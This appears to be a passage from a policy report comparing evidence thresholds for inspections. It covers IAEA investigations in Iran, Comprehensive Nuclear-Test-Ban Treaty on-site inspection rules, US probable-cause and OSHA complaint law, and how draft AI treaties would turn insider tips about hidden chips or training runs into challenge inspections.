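However, the calculation doesn't rule out planted evidence, because a saboteur who spread uranium at a site would expect the inspectors to find it. Iran has blamed sabotage for the particles, and wrote in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that its security services had found new clues to sabotage, which it presented to the Agency that May. The idea is not absurd, given that Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and stole an archive.

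Other evidence counts against sabotage. Most of Varamin's buildings had come down in 2004, fourteen years before the theft, and the Agency says that particles from Turquzabad match some from one of Iran's own laboratories. A saboteur would have needed the right kind of uranium and a way to make Iran clean up the sites. Iran's innocent explanations were also weak in places. It said that Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate, but inspectors found none. Still, some evidence remains unexplained, including uranium found at Turquzabad that was enriched to as much as 18 per cent. According to Iran's note, the Agency had no assessment of where it came from either.

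Particles also do not show what people were doing at a site. Iran said that the suspect buildings at Marivan had belonged to a mine, and in May 2023 the Agency accepted this as a possible explanation for the uranium and stopped pursuing the question. But in 2025 it concluded that Iran had tested explosives there for a bomb, based partly on photographs that another government supplied and that Iran calls inauthentic.

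### Did inspectors become a channel for hostile intelligence?

Israel influenced where the inspectors went by choosing what to steal and what to hand over. The Agency could check the documents it received but not whether Israel had left some out. Even an honest process of corroboration would investigate countries with capable enemies more often than those without. Iran has also pointed out how closely inspectors already watched it. In 2019 it received 432 of the 466 inspections in its category of states, though most of these were at declared facilities and would not have found a hidden site.

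The Agency's best defence is that it used the documents to ask questions and then took its own samples, rather than asking anyone to accept them on trust. It also told Iran in detail what its questions were based on. Curveball's account had been part of the American case for war, whereas the Agency needed the archive only as grounds for taking swabs. If it had refused to use the documents because of who had supplied them, any state could have kept inspectors away from a site by pointing out that the information came from its enemies.

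Information can also flow the other way, from inspectors to the hostile government, as it did in UNSCOM's time. The Permanent Mission of Iran (2020) urged the Agency to protect confidential information, including what it shares with member governments. Israel belongs to the IAEA, although not to the NPT, so it can read the Agency's reports to the Board, which gave it a partial check on its own intelligence. The public record does not show that inspectors passed Israel anything more. The one leak for which the Agency says it has conclusive evidence went to Iran, which obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

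### From the non-compliance finding to the loss of access

Iran stopped applying the Protocol again in February 2021, so the Agency lost its right to make short-notice visits to undeclared places. It continued to ask for explanations, and in November 2024 the Board requested a full assessment. In the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme. Iran had then kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018, and the Agency did not know its current location.

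On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully with this investigation. The next day Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States joined on 21 June. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, a day after Iran told the Agency about it, but the attack forced them to cancel. A year later the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

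There is no public evidence that the Board's decision caused the attack, which Israel must have planned well before. But Israel had supplied documents that helped start the investigation, and it bombed Iran a day after the Board acted on that investigation. In 1993, North Korea had argued that inspections based on an enemy's intelligence would help that enemy in a war. Since June 2025, governments asked to accept such inspections have had a much better reason to fear this, even if the inspectors have done nothing wrong.

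In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency by law. That September it agreed on new procedures with Grossi, and inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after European governments restored UN sanctions and the Board passed another resolution. The Agency stopped almost all its remaining work when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

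Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have seen no other facility since the second war began, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Since June 2025 the Agency has been unable to check about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. It therefore knows less about Iran's declared material than it did before the exiles' press conference. In November Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

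## Written standards of evidence: the test ban treaty and US inspection law

In Iran, IAEA officials used their own judgment to decide whether a stolen archive justified a visit. Some other rules specify what evidence justifies entry. The treaty with the strictest evidence rules is the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never taken effect. American law has more detailed standards for tips because its courts have argued about them for decades.

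### A request needs technical data

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can leak radioactive gas, so distant instruments can often detect it. The treaty therefore set up an International Monitoring System, which has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Some stations record earth tremors, others sound waves in the sea or air, and others radioactive particles.

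Article IV of the test ban treaty gives every member the right to request an on-site inspection of another. The text is in CTBTO (2023), a booklet from the organisation preparing to run the treaty. A request must rest on data from the monitoring system, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. Governments must gather the technical information in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty.

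A report from a technician at a test site fits neither category. FAS's *Article IV*, a copy of the US government's commentary, lists satellites, ships, aircraft, ground stations and sensors like those in the monitoring system as examples of national technical means under the treaty. The list is open-ended, but everything on it is equipment. An insider's word alone therefore appears insufficient, however credible the insider.

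Some governments wanted an even narrower rule that also excluded satellites and other national means. According to the commentary, they argued that a few rich states had most of these and would use them selectively. The United States insisted on including them. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* records that China held firmly to its position on possible abuse of inspections until late in the talks. A proposal to accept informants' reports would probably have met even stronger resistance, since anyone can claim to have an informant.

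An insider tip could still help in three ways:

- A request must give the estimated place, depth and time of the event, and include all the data behind it. A technician who named a day and a tunnel could tell analysts which hours of seismic records to re-examine.
- While the request is pending, the Director-General must pass on to the Executive Council any information that any member provides about the event. A government could therefore submit an insider's account as a supplement, as long as the request itself rested on technical data.
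- Inspectors may have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres, so they would gain a great deal from knowing which tunnel to start with.

### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

The negotiators also disagreed about who should be able to stop an inspection. Some governments wanted a "red light" system like the chemical treaty's, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the council must vote to approve an inspection, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators settled on a green light, with at least 30 votes in favour from the 51-member council.

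Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. If both have seats, 49 members remain, and the request fails if 20 of them vote against it, abstain or stay away. Under the chemical treaty, opponents need 31 votes to block a request.

The accused state learns of the request within six hours. The Director-General asks it for an explanation, which it must supply within 72 hours. The council has 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the request. This is slow compared with the chemical treaty, but a nuclear test leaves a cavity or damaged rock that nobody can remove in a week.

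An inspection is easier to continue than to start. After 25 days the team sends the council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to stop it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a majority in favour. An inspection normally lasts up to 60 days, and the council can add 70 more, whereas challenge inspectors get 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. So an accused state has more reason to resist the first vote, because losing it means a much longer inspection.

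The council can also penalize a government whose request it rejects as frivolous or abusive. It can charge the government for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and bar it from the council for a time. The chemical treaty mentions only making the government pay costs. A government with a convincing informant but a faint seismic signal might well hesitate to make a request.

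No one has used these procedures in a real case. Open Nuclear Network (2024), a report on enforcing the test ban, noted that inspectors had practised on-site inspections and planned another exercise for 2025, but that the treaty's procedure for asking another state for an explanation had received far less attention. That state has 48 hours to reply, compared with ten days under the chemical treaty. The procedure does not restrict the type of evidence, so a government with only an insider's word could at least ask for an explanation.

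### Three inspections a year or seven

Governments had tried to settle the same problem more than thirty years earlier by negotiating a yearly number of inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three a year on Soviet territory to check a complete test ban. The United States, which had once asked for about twenty, wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the dispute mattered because seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, while inspections also gave opportunities to spy.

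Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. Neither came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five might not have produced a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

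An annual limit can stand in for an evidence threshold. A government with only a few inspections will want to spend them on its best leads, so nobody has to check how good each lead is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 tremors a year could be either tests or earthquakes, and that one of them is a test. If the other side picks places to inspect at random, its chance of picking the right one is

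n ÷ M

where n is the number of inspections and M the number of suspicious events. Seven inspections give 10 per cent, and three give about 4 per cent. If an insider reports that the test took place in one region, which had only ten of the tremors, the chances rise to 70 and 30 per cent. A good tip with three inspections is worth far more than seven inspections without one.

Giving each side a set number of visits also helps protect informants, because the requesting state can act on a tip without explaining why it chose a site. The inspected government may still guess that there was a tip, particularly if the inspectors go straight to the right tunnel.

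Limiting the number of inspections has two serious weaknesses. A government that has used up its annual quota cannot inspect in response to a strong tip that arrives in November, and the other side knows this. Acting on a false tip also uses up an inspection, so someone could exhaust the quota by supplying several.

### The accusation against China

Accusations of secret testing returned in November 2025, when President Trump told CBS that Russia and China were testing secretly. He had called for American tests to resume shortly before. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also accused it of "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. China called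 the claims "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation, replied that the monitoring system had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. But the system can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). The lack of a detection is therefore weak evidence against a smaller or muffled test.

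Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti (2026), he said that one of the monitoring system's stations, in Kazakhstan, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 near China's Lop Nor test site. He thought it looked like a single explosion, unlike an earthquake or the series of blasts used in mining. Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020*, a summary of a Reuters report, adds that the test ban organisation considered the data insufficient to confirm this. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies studied satellite images of the site and could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

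An insider could be especially useful in a case like this, because even a perfect seismic record of a small blast may not show whether it was nuclear. China, Russia and the United States are all believed to carry out experiments with conventional explosives and nuclear material. The American experiments do not set off a chain reaction, and the dispute is about whether the Chinese and Russian ones do. NPR quotes Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College, who points out that the treaty doesn't define an explosion, so China and Russia may think it allows very small chain reactions. A physicist at Lop Nor would know what happened in the tunnel, but the treaty's rule on inspection requests appears to exclude that physicist's word, even in cases like this, where the sensors are weakest.

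The rule has no practical effect yet, because no member can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, puts total ratifications at 179.

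If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, the tremor would probably have met the rule on evidence, since one of the system's own stations recorded it. The United States would then have needed 30 governments to believe its reading of one faint signal. An inspection now would be much less informative than one made then, because inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce in the surrounding rock, and it loses half its activity every 35 days. Inspectors would have to work out where to drill for longer-lived traces.

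Without the treaty, any visit would need China's consent. China could invite foreign experts to Lop Nor, and the United States could offer access to its Nevada site in return. Meanwhile, the United States is working on detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment meant to help it spot muffled tests.

### When an American owner refuses a treaty inspection

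Both the test ban treaty and the chemical treaty let an inspected state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. In the United States this means the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and requires "probable cause" for a warrant. When the Senate approved the chemical treaty in 1997, it insisted that these rules apply to inspections of private property.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent to an inspection, which they may refuse without giving a reason. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant by showing that the site was chosen fairly under the treaty. If they refuse a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires a magistrate judge to find probable cause based on sworn evidence that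 describes the place to be searched.

American law requires more than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because a judge would have to assess the evidence and the OPCW does not. The judge would depend on what the requesting state had chosen to reveal, and the lawyers seeking the warrant would work for the government accused in the request.

The Chamberlain scenario shows how this could go wrong. If the complex were in Ohio, another country asked to inspect it, and the owner refused, a careful judge might well deny the warrant. The citizen whose report the mandate mentions saw nothing herself and never learned the worker's name, and the photographs show only a factory operating at night. The intercepted call, which the request left out, might have changed the result.

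The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which gives no right of refusal. An accused government could copy either provision, and other members would have difficulty objecting if the United States had relied on it first.

### How American courts weigh a tip

The Supreme Court set the modern test for probable cause in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of selling drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the boot. Officers found that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents watched him land, go to a motel room registered to his wife and set off north by car the next morning.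 A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

Earlier decisions had required the police to show separately how an informant knew something and why they should believe him. The Court instead asked whether all the circumstances together showed a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place, so strength on one point could now offset weakness on another. The Court agreed that the letter alone would not have been enough, because it gave no sign of how the writer knew and no reason to trust him. The police work made up for these gaps, even though Sue drove back with her husband instead of flying home as the writer had predicted.

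The police can briefly stop someone on weaker evidence, called reasonable suspicion. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told the police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave a certain flat at a certain time, in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken tail light, and drive to Dobey's Motel with cocaine in a brown case. Officers saw her get into the car and take the most direct route towards the motel, and stopped her just before she reached it. They found marijuana in the brown case. The Court called this a close case but upheld the stop because few people could have known where she was about to go, even though anyone could have described the parked car.

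*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) reached the opposite result. An anonymous caller reported that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers went there, searched a young man who fitted the description and found a gun. The Court unanimously held that the search was illegal. The accurate description helped the police find the right person, but did not show that the caller knew anything about a gun. Finding the gun did not make the search legal, because the police had to justify it by what they knew beforehand.

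This distinction is very useful for judging insider tips about weapons. If somebody reports a secret laboratory behind a railway yard, and satellites show a building there, the images confirm only that the source has seen the building. A CIA officer raised the same objection to Curveball's supporting evidence in 2002. A source who predicts something hidden, such as a convoy leaving on a certain night, gives analysts a much better test. This test takes time and works best while the source is still inside. Pasechnik and Kamel could describe what they had seen but could not predict upcoming deliveries.

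The Court also treats named informants differently from anonymous ones. It noted in *J.L.* that police can assess a known informant's reputation and hold them responsible for lying. A foreign government cannot easily prosecute an exile for a false report, though it can withhold asylum or money.

### Complaints from employees

Workplace safety law requires much less of an insider. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employee who believes that a violation threatens physical harm can request an inspection by OSHA, the federal safety agency. The complaint must be in writing, signed and reasonably specific. If OSHA finds reasonable grounds to believe that the danger exists, it must inspect as soon as practicable, even if nobody has corroborated the complaint.

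For weaker complaints, those that are unsigned or come from former employees, OSHA often phones or writes to the employer instead of inspecting, and expects a written answer within five working days. It may inspect if the answer is poor. This suits doubtful safety tips, because an employer who fixes a missing guard rail after a warning has done what OSHA wanted. Under an arms-control treaty, a similar warning could let a government clear out a weapons laboratory and destroy the evidence.

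The law protects both the surprise of an inspection and the employee whose complaint prompts it. Anyone who gives an employer unauthorised notice of an inspection can go to prison for up to six months. The employer receives a copy of the complaint, but the employee can ask OSHA to leave out their name. The law also forbids employers to punish employees for complaining, although in a small workshop an employer may easily guess who complained.

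The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that OSHA needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry. OSHA can get one by showing specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan, which requires no suspicion. Neither route requires the probable cause of criminal law. Federal appeals courts have generally accepted employees' complaints as specific evidence, but some have limited the inspection to the subject of the complaint. In *Donovan v. Sarasota Concrete* (1982), for example, a court held that a complaint about particular hazards did not by itself justify searching the whole workplace.

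These inspections often find violations. OSHA's recent benchmarks for evaluating state safety agencies imply that roughly seven in ten safety inspections and six in ten health inspections find at least one. These figures cover inspections of all kinds, including those after accidents, so they are only a rough guide to inspections prompted by complaints. The violation found may also differ from the one the employee reported. For example, an inspector who came about fumes may cite an unguarded saw.

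The contrast with Iraq, where intelligence services' tips led UNMOVIC to only three finds, is still large. Safety rules are numerous and ordinary workplaces often break one, whereas few states have a hidden weapons plant. When real violations are rare, a much larger share of equally good tips will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders report 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of innocent sites. If half of 1,000 sites are in violation, 400 of the 425 tips are true. If only ten are in violation, eight of about 58 tips are true. An arms inspectorate that copied OSHA's rule should therefore expect most of its visits to find nothing, even if its informants were as honest as OSHA's.

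### From the weakest rule to the strongest

The table arranges the rules by how much evidence they require, starting with the least.

| Inspection or search | What justifies it | Can one insider's word be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspection under a neutral plan | Fair selection, with no suspicion | No tip needed |
| Workplace inspection after a complaint | Reasonable grounds to believe that a danger exists | Yes, if signed and specific |
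| Brief police stop | Reasonable suspicion | Usually, if the informant is known and reliable; an anonymous tip needs signs of reliability |
| Challenge inspection of an unwilling American owner | Probable cause | Possibly, if a named insider saw the violation |
| Test ban inspection | Technical data and 30 of 51 council votes | Apparently not |

The last row is less comparable than the others. The American rules concern how likely a violation is, and in principle almost any kind of evidence can help establish that. The test ban treaty sets no level of probability. A request can rest on a faint signal that could be a mining blast, but apparently not on a sworn statement from the engineer who fired the shot. The members voting on the request then decide how much weight to give the signal.

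The rules become stricter roughly as inspections place a greater burden on the inspected side. A safety inspector looks at a workshop for a few hours or days, and the likely penalty is a fine. Test ban inspectors could spend months at a military site. The rules do not become looser as the potential harm from a missed violation grows, even though a hidden weapons programme is far more dangerous than a saw without a guard. In *Florida v. J.L.* the Supreme Court left open whether a report of a bomb might justify a search on weaker evidence than a report of a gun. Treaties could likewise accept weaker evidence for the gravest violations, but the test ban treaty, which deals with nuclear weapons, has the strictest rule of those compared here.

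## Draft AI treaties: who could order an inspection, and the politics of asking

No AI treaty exists yet, so the rules for turning an insider tip into an inspection are still proposals. The most detailed are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published in November 2025. They want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until it is safe. Their draft would ban the largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. It would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in declared data centres under constant monitoring.

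The researchers included challenge inspections to catch what this monitoring would miss, such as hidden chips or forbidden research. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Entry within 24 hours

Under the MIRI draft, an insider can report a violation to a member government or to the agreement's own technical body, anonymously if they prefer. The draft covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers. Members may not punish them or their families, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts do not bind them. Governments must offer them asylum and help them travel safely.

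Under the draft agreement, "credible information" from any source can lead to a challenge inspection. A government may request one, or the agreement's Executive Council may take up a case based on the technical body's own analysis. An insider tip could therefore reach the council without a government sponsor. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow this.

Once the council calls for an inspection, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member government may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting state and the inspected state must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

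These terms are much tougher than the chemical treaty's, under which an inspected state can keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for 108 hours after they land. Searching people, which chemical inspectors may not do, could turn up a disk in someone's bag but cannot stop anyone from deleting data or sending it over a network.

The 24 hours start only when the council calls for the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. The chemical treaty gives its council 12 hours to decide, and the test ban treaty gives its council 96. Since the United States and China would both sit on the council, either could read an accusation against itself and start removing evidence long before the 24 hours began.

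The draft also calls for the site to be watched by officials from "a Party", which could mean the inspected state's own police. The OPCW did not trust a similar arrangement under the chemical treaty. Foreign officials could reach the gate in time only if they were already in the country, and some might be, because the draft would station inspectors at declared data centres.

Joint approval of the inspectors could give the accused another way to obstruct an inspection. Under the draft, the technical body would maintain lists of approved inspectors. This would work well if both sides had to accept anyone on the lists. But if the accused could reject each team as it formed, it could delay the visit indefinitely.

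### Consensus or a majority

MIRI's researchers say they modelled their draft's challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the voting rule. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to block it. An inspection under the MIRI draft needs the consensus of a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

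A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would set up a council of 15 governments, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Under Article X, a majority of the council could approve an inspection.

| | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Book website |
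|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 governments |
| Vote needed to inspect | Consensus | Majority (8 of 15) |
| Can the United States or China block an inspection of itself? | Yes | Not alone |
| Time to open the site | 24 hours from the council's call | The same |
| Inspectors | Approved by both sides | International officials approved by both sides |
| Yearly limit per country | 20, which consensus can change | 20, which a majority can change |

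The website's version still gives the accused a good chance of blocking an inspection. Its articles on the council and on inspections do not stop the accused from voting, whereas the chemical treaty does. If the United States asked to inspect a site in China and Russia sided with China, the Americans would need eight of the remaining 13 votes, including their own. The request would fail if six of those 13 governments voted against it, abstained or stayed away. China trades heavily with most of the world and might well find six.

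The case for consensus is that Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to sign anything else. The MIRI researchers argue that decision-making should reflect that these two countries matter most in AI. Consensus could work fairly well against third countries, because the two governments could order an inspection of, say, a data centre in the Gulf without the host country having a vote. But either government could also block an inspection to protect a friendly country.

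If the host can refuse any inspection, a limit of 20 adds little. A treaty between two rivals would do better to entitle each side to inspect up to 20 sites of its choice a year, without a vote or a stated reason. New START gave each side such a right for declared bases. An entitlement would also protect insiders in the same way as a yearly quota of test ban inspections. Twenty visits to any building in the country would be far more intrusive than visits to missile bases, so the two sides would probably settle on fewer.

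### What "credible" has to decide

Neither version defines "credible", though the MIRI draft defines 20 other terms. This may not matter much for starting an inspection, because a government that wanted to stop one could vote against it under any definition. Under consensus, information is credible if both governments accept it, and under majority voting, if eight do.

The vagueness does more harm in the rules on whistleblowers. The draft protects people who "in good faith" provide "credible information", so an engineer who sincerely reported something that turned out to be wrong might lose protection. They could not know beforehand whether others would find the report credible. It would be better to protect anyone who honestly and reasonably believed their report, and to let the council decide separately whether it justified an inspection.

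The word also appears in the draft's rules on force. A government with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and sanctions and other pressure should come first except in an emergency. The government does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards.

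An inspection of China would therefore need China's consent, but the United States could decide alone to attack a Chinese data centre. The researchers regard this threat as essential to deterrence, and it would give an innocent state a strong reason to let inspectors in. But it would also make a false tip far more dangerous, because an informant like Curveball who falsely reported a secret training run could help justify air strikes before any inspector had seen the building. A simple safeguard would be to forbid attacks based mainly on an insider tip unless the accused state had first refused an inspection, although a government that feared superintelligence was weeks away would be tempted to ignore the rule.

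### Inspections that nobody has to request

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) proposes starting some inspections automatically. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity supply, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in computing activity would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another. Inspectors could also make routine visits and respond to governments' requests. The proposal came out of a two-day research sprint and is only a sketch.

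They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great-power protector. Russia's protection of Syria fits this explanation, but governments also had other reasons, such as easier alternatives and the fear of exposing sources. An automatic trigger would reduce that fear, because if visits regularly followed anomalies, the inspected state could not tell whether a tip had prompted a particular visit. A government could also pass a tip to the network's analysts, who would look more closely at the suspected site's data.

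The main weakness is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network checks 2,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags one innocent site in a hundred. The false alarms in a year would come to

2,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 240

Even if half of the sites were in one country, that country would receive 120 unnecessary visits a year, six times the MIRI draft's limit. Analysts could raise the threshold for flagging an anomaly, but they would then miss more real violations. A data centre's workload can change for many innocent reasons, such as a new customer or a broken cooling system. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

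The network would also be weakest at detecting hidden chips, where insiders are most useful. It could compare a declared data centre's readings with its normal pattern, but hidden chips would send no readings, and their owner could power them with private generators. Chip export records might show that some chips were missing, but not where they were.

Even when an inspection is triggered automatically, the inspected state can still refuse to admit inspectors. North Korea did so in 1993, even though the IAEA's own samples, rather than another government's accusation, had prompted the request.

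Finding people to interpret the anomalies would be hard too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Why better monitoring may not make agreement easier

In August 2026 Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warned that any increase in access also gives the other side more chances to spy. He considers an agreement much milder than MIRI's. The United States and China would keep developing AI but declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. To check even this, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory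 organises its research.

AI makes this problem worse, because better models will be able to extract more from old data. A government deciding what to hand over has to consider what a rival might learn from it years later.

Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to limit access, and limited access leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He concludes that a technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

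This is a good account of how negotiations could fail, but the loop isn't inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted increasingly intrusive inspections from the late 1980s, probably in part because missile bases contain fewer unrelated secrets than data centres do. Daley proposes to slow the loop by designing checks to reveal only whether a state is complying, and by letting the inspected state verify what the monitors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

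Precise insider tips could help here by allowing narrow inspections. If an engineer reports that a particular team used particular racks in March, inspectors can limit their questions to those racks and that month. A report that a company is "training something secret" would require a search of the whole company.

The technology for narrow checks is still immature. One method reruns a sample of the work that a data centre has declared and compares the results. Amodo, a verification firm, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing other methods while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Amodo also expects governments to combine such tools with intelligence and whistleblowers.

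Daley also points out that finding a banned run after somebody has trained and copied the model gives governments information but no warning, so he wants a rapid challenge process. The MIRI draft's 24 hours would be fast enough, but its open-ended council debate would not.

### A first request: the accuser

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and an engineer in Hangzhou learns that her company is training a model above the limit in an undeclared building.

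A Chinese insider who sends a tip to the technical body may also be sending it to her own government. The draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Another clause requires it to protect a whistleblower's identity and reveal it only when strictly necessary, but the inspection article does not say which rule prevails. Even if the technical body removed her name, Beijing could read the rest of the report.

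It would probably not take long to identify the insider. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff worldwide, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A description of one project in one building might narrow the search to a few dozen people.

She would be safer at an American consulate, where only American officials would see her report until Washington chose to use it. If the treaty's own channel is the most dangerous one for a citizen of either leading power, that is a serious flaw. The simplest fix would be to let the technical body share monitoring data automatically but require a whistleblower's consent before sharing their report. The inspection article on the book's website would allow this, because it has no rule that everything must be shared with Washington and Beijing.

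The draft would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked in restricted fields. Each researcher's home state may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Supervision would protect researchers from foreign pressure, but few would accuse their employer with an official of their own government in the room.

The American president would then have to decide whether to accuse China, and in late 2026 he would have good reasons not to. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027, and Trump wanted China to do more for American farmers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. President Bush had similar reasons to stay silent about germ weapons when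 he met Gorbachev at Malta.

If the president did act, he would probably start with the draft's procedure for questions. The accused government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, which would give a guilty company most of a week to move its chips. The concern also goes to the council and the head of the technical body, so it would be less private than the protest that the ambassadors delivered in Moscow in 1990. The draft does not require a government to ask first, and the chemical experts' advice to go straight to inspection when suspicions are serious applies here too.

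### The accused government's reply

China could simply refuse to join a consensus. Its refusal would tell other governments much less than North Korea's did in 1993, because a government with a veto can refuse for many reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guilty China would refuse 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one, worried about American spies, 80 per cent of the time. Someone who had thought guilt and innocence equally likely should now put the chance of guilt at

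0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.8) = 0.54

With the numbers used earlier for North Korea, the figure was 0.75. If everybody expects a state to use its veto, it can refuse an inspection without raising much suspicion, and the threat to publicise the refusal loses much of its force.

Beijing is more likely to bargain than to refuse outright. It could agree to open the building if Washington opened an American laboratory in return. The Russians obtained return visits this way after Pasechnik's defection, including some to Pfizer. The United States could accept, but it would be trading access to an innocent American company for access to a suspect Chinese one, and the American company would object.

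Beijing could also respond outside the treaty. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente. Each side therefore already had disputes it could escalate in reply to an accusation. A more drastic response would be to leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. Small countries might obey this rule, but China or the United States would almost certainly keep the chips.

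The engineer would be the easiest target. Punishing her would violate the agreement, but the council could find a violation only by consensus, so China could also block any finding that it had imprisoned her. Asylum would be of real use only if she left before anyone made an accusation, as Pasechnik did.

### If the tip concerns an American laboratory

American employees who distrust their company can talk to journalists or Congress, and they are much less likely than Chinese engineers to go to prison for it. Evidence against American companies would therefore become public more often. China could request an inspection based on a newspaper article, without exposing any source, and its requests might be better documented than those of the United States even if both countries obeyed the rules equally well.

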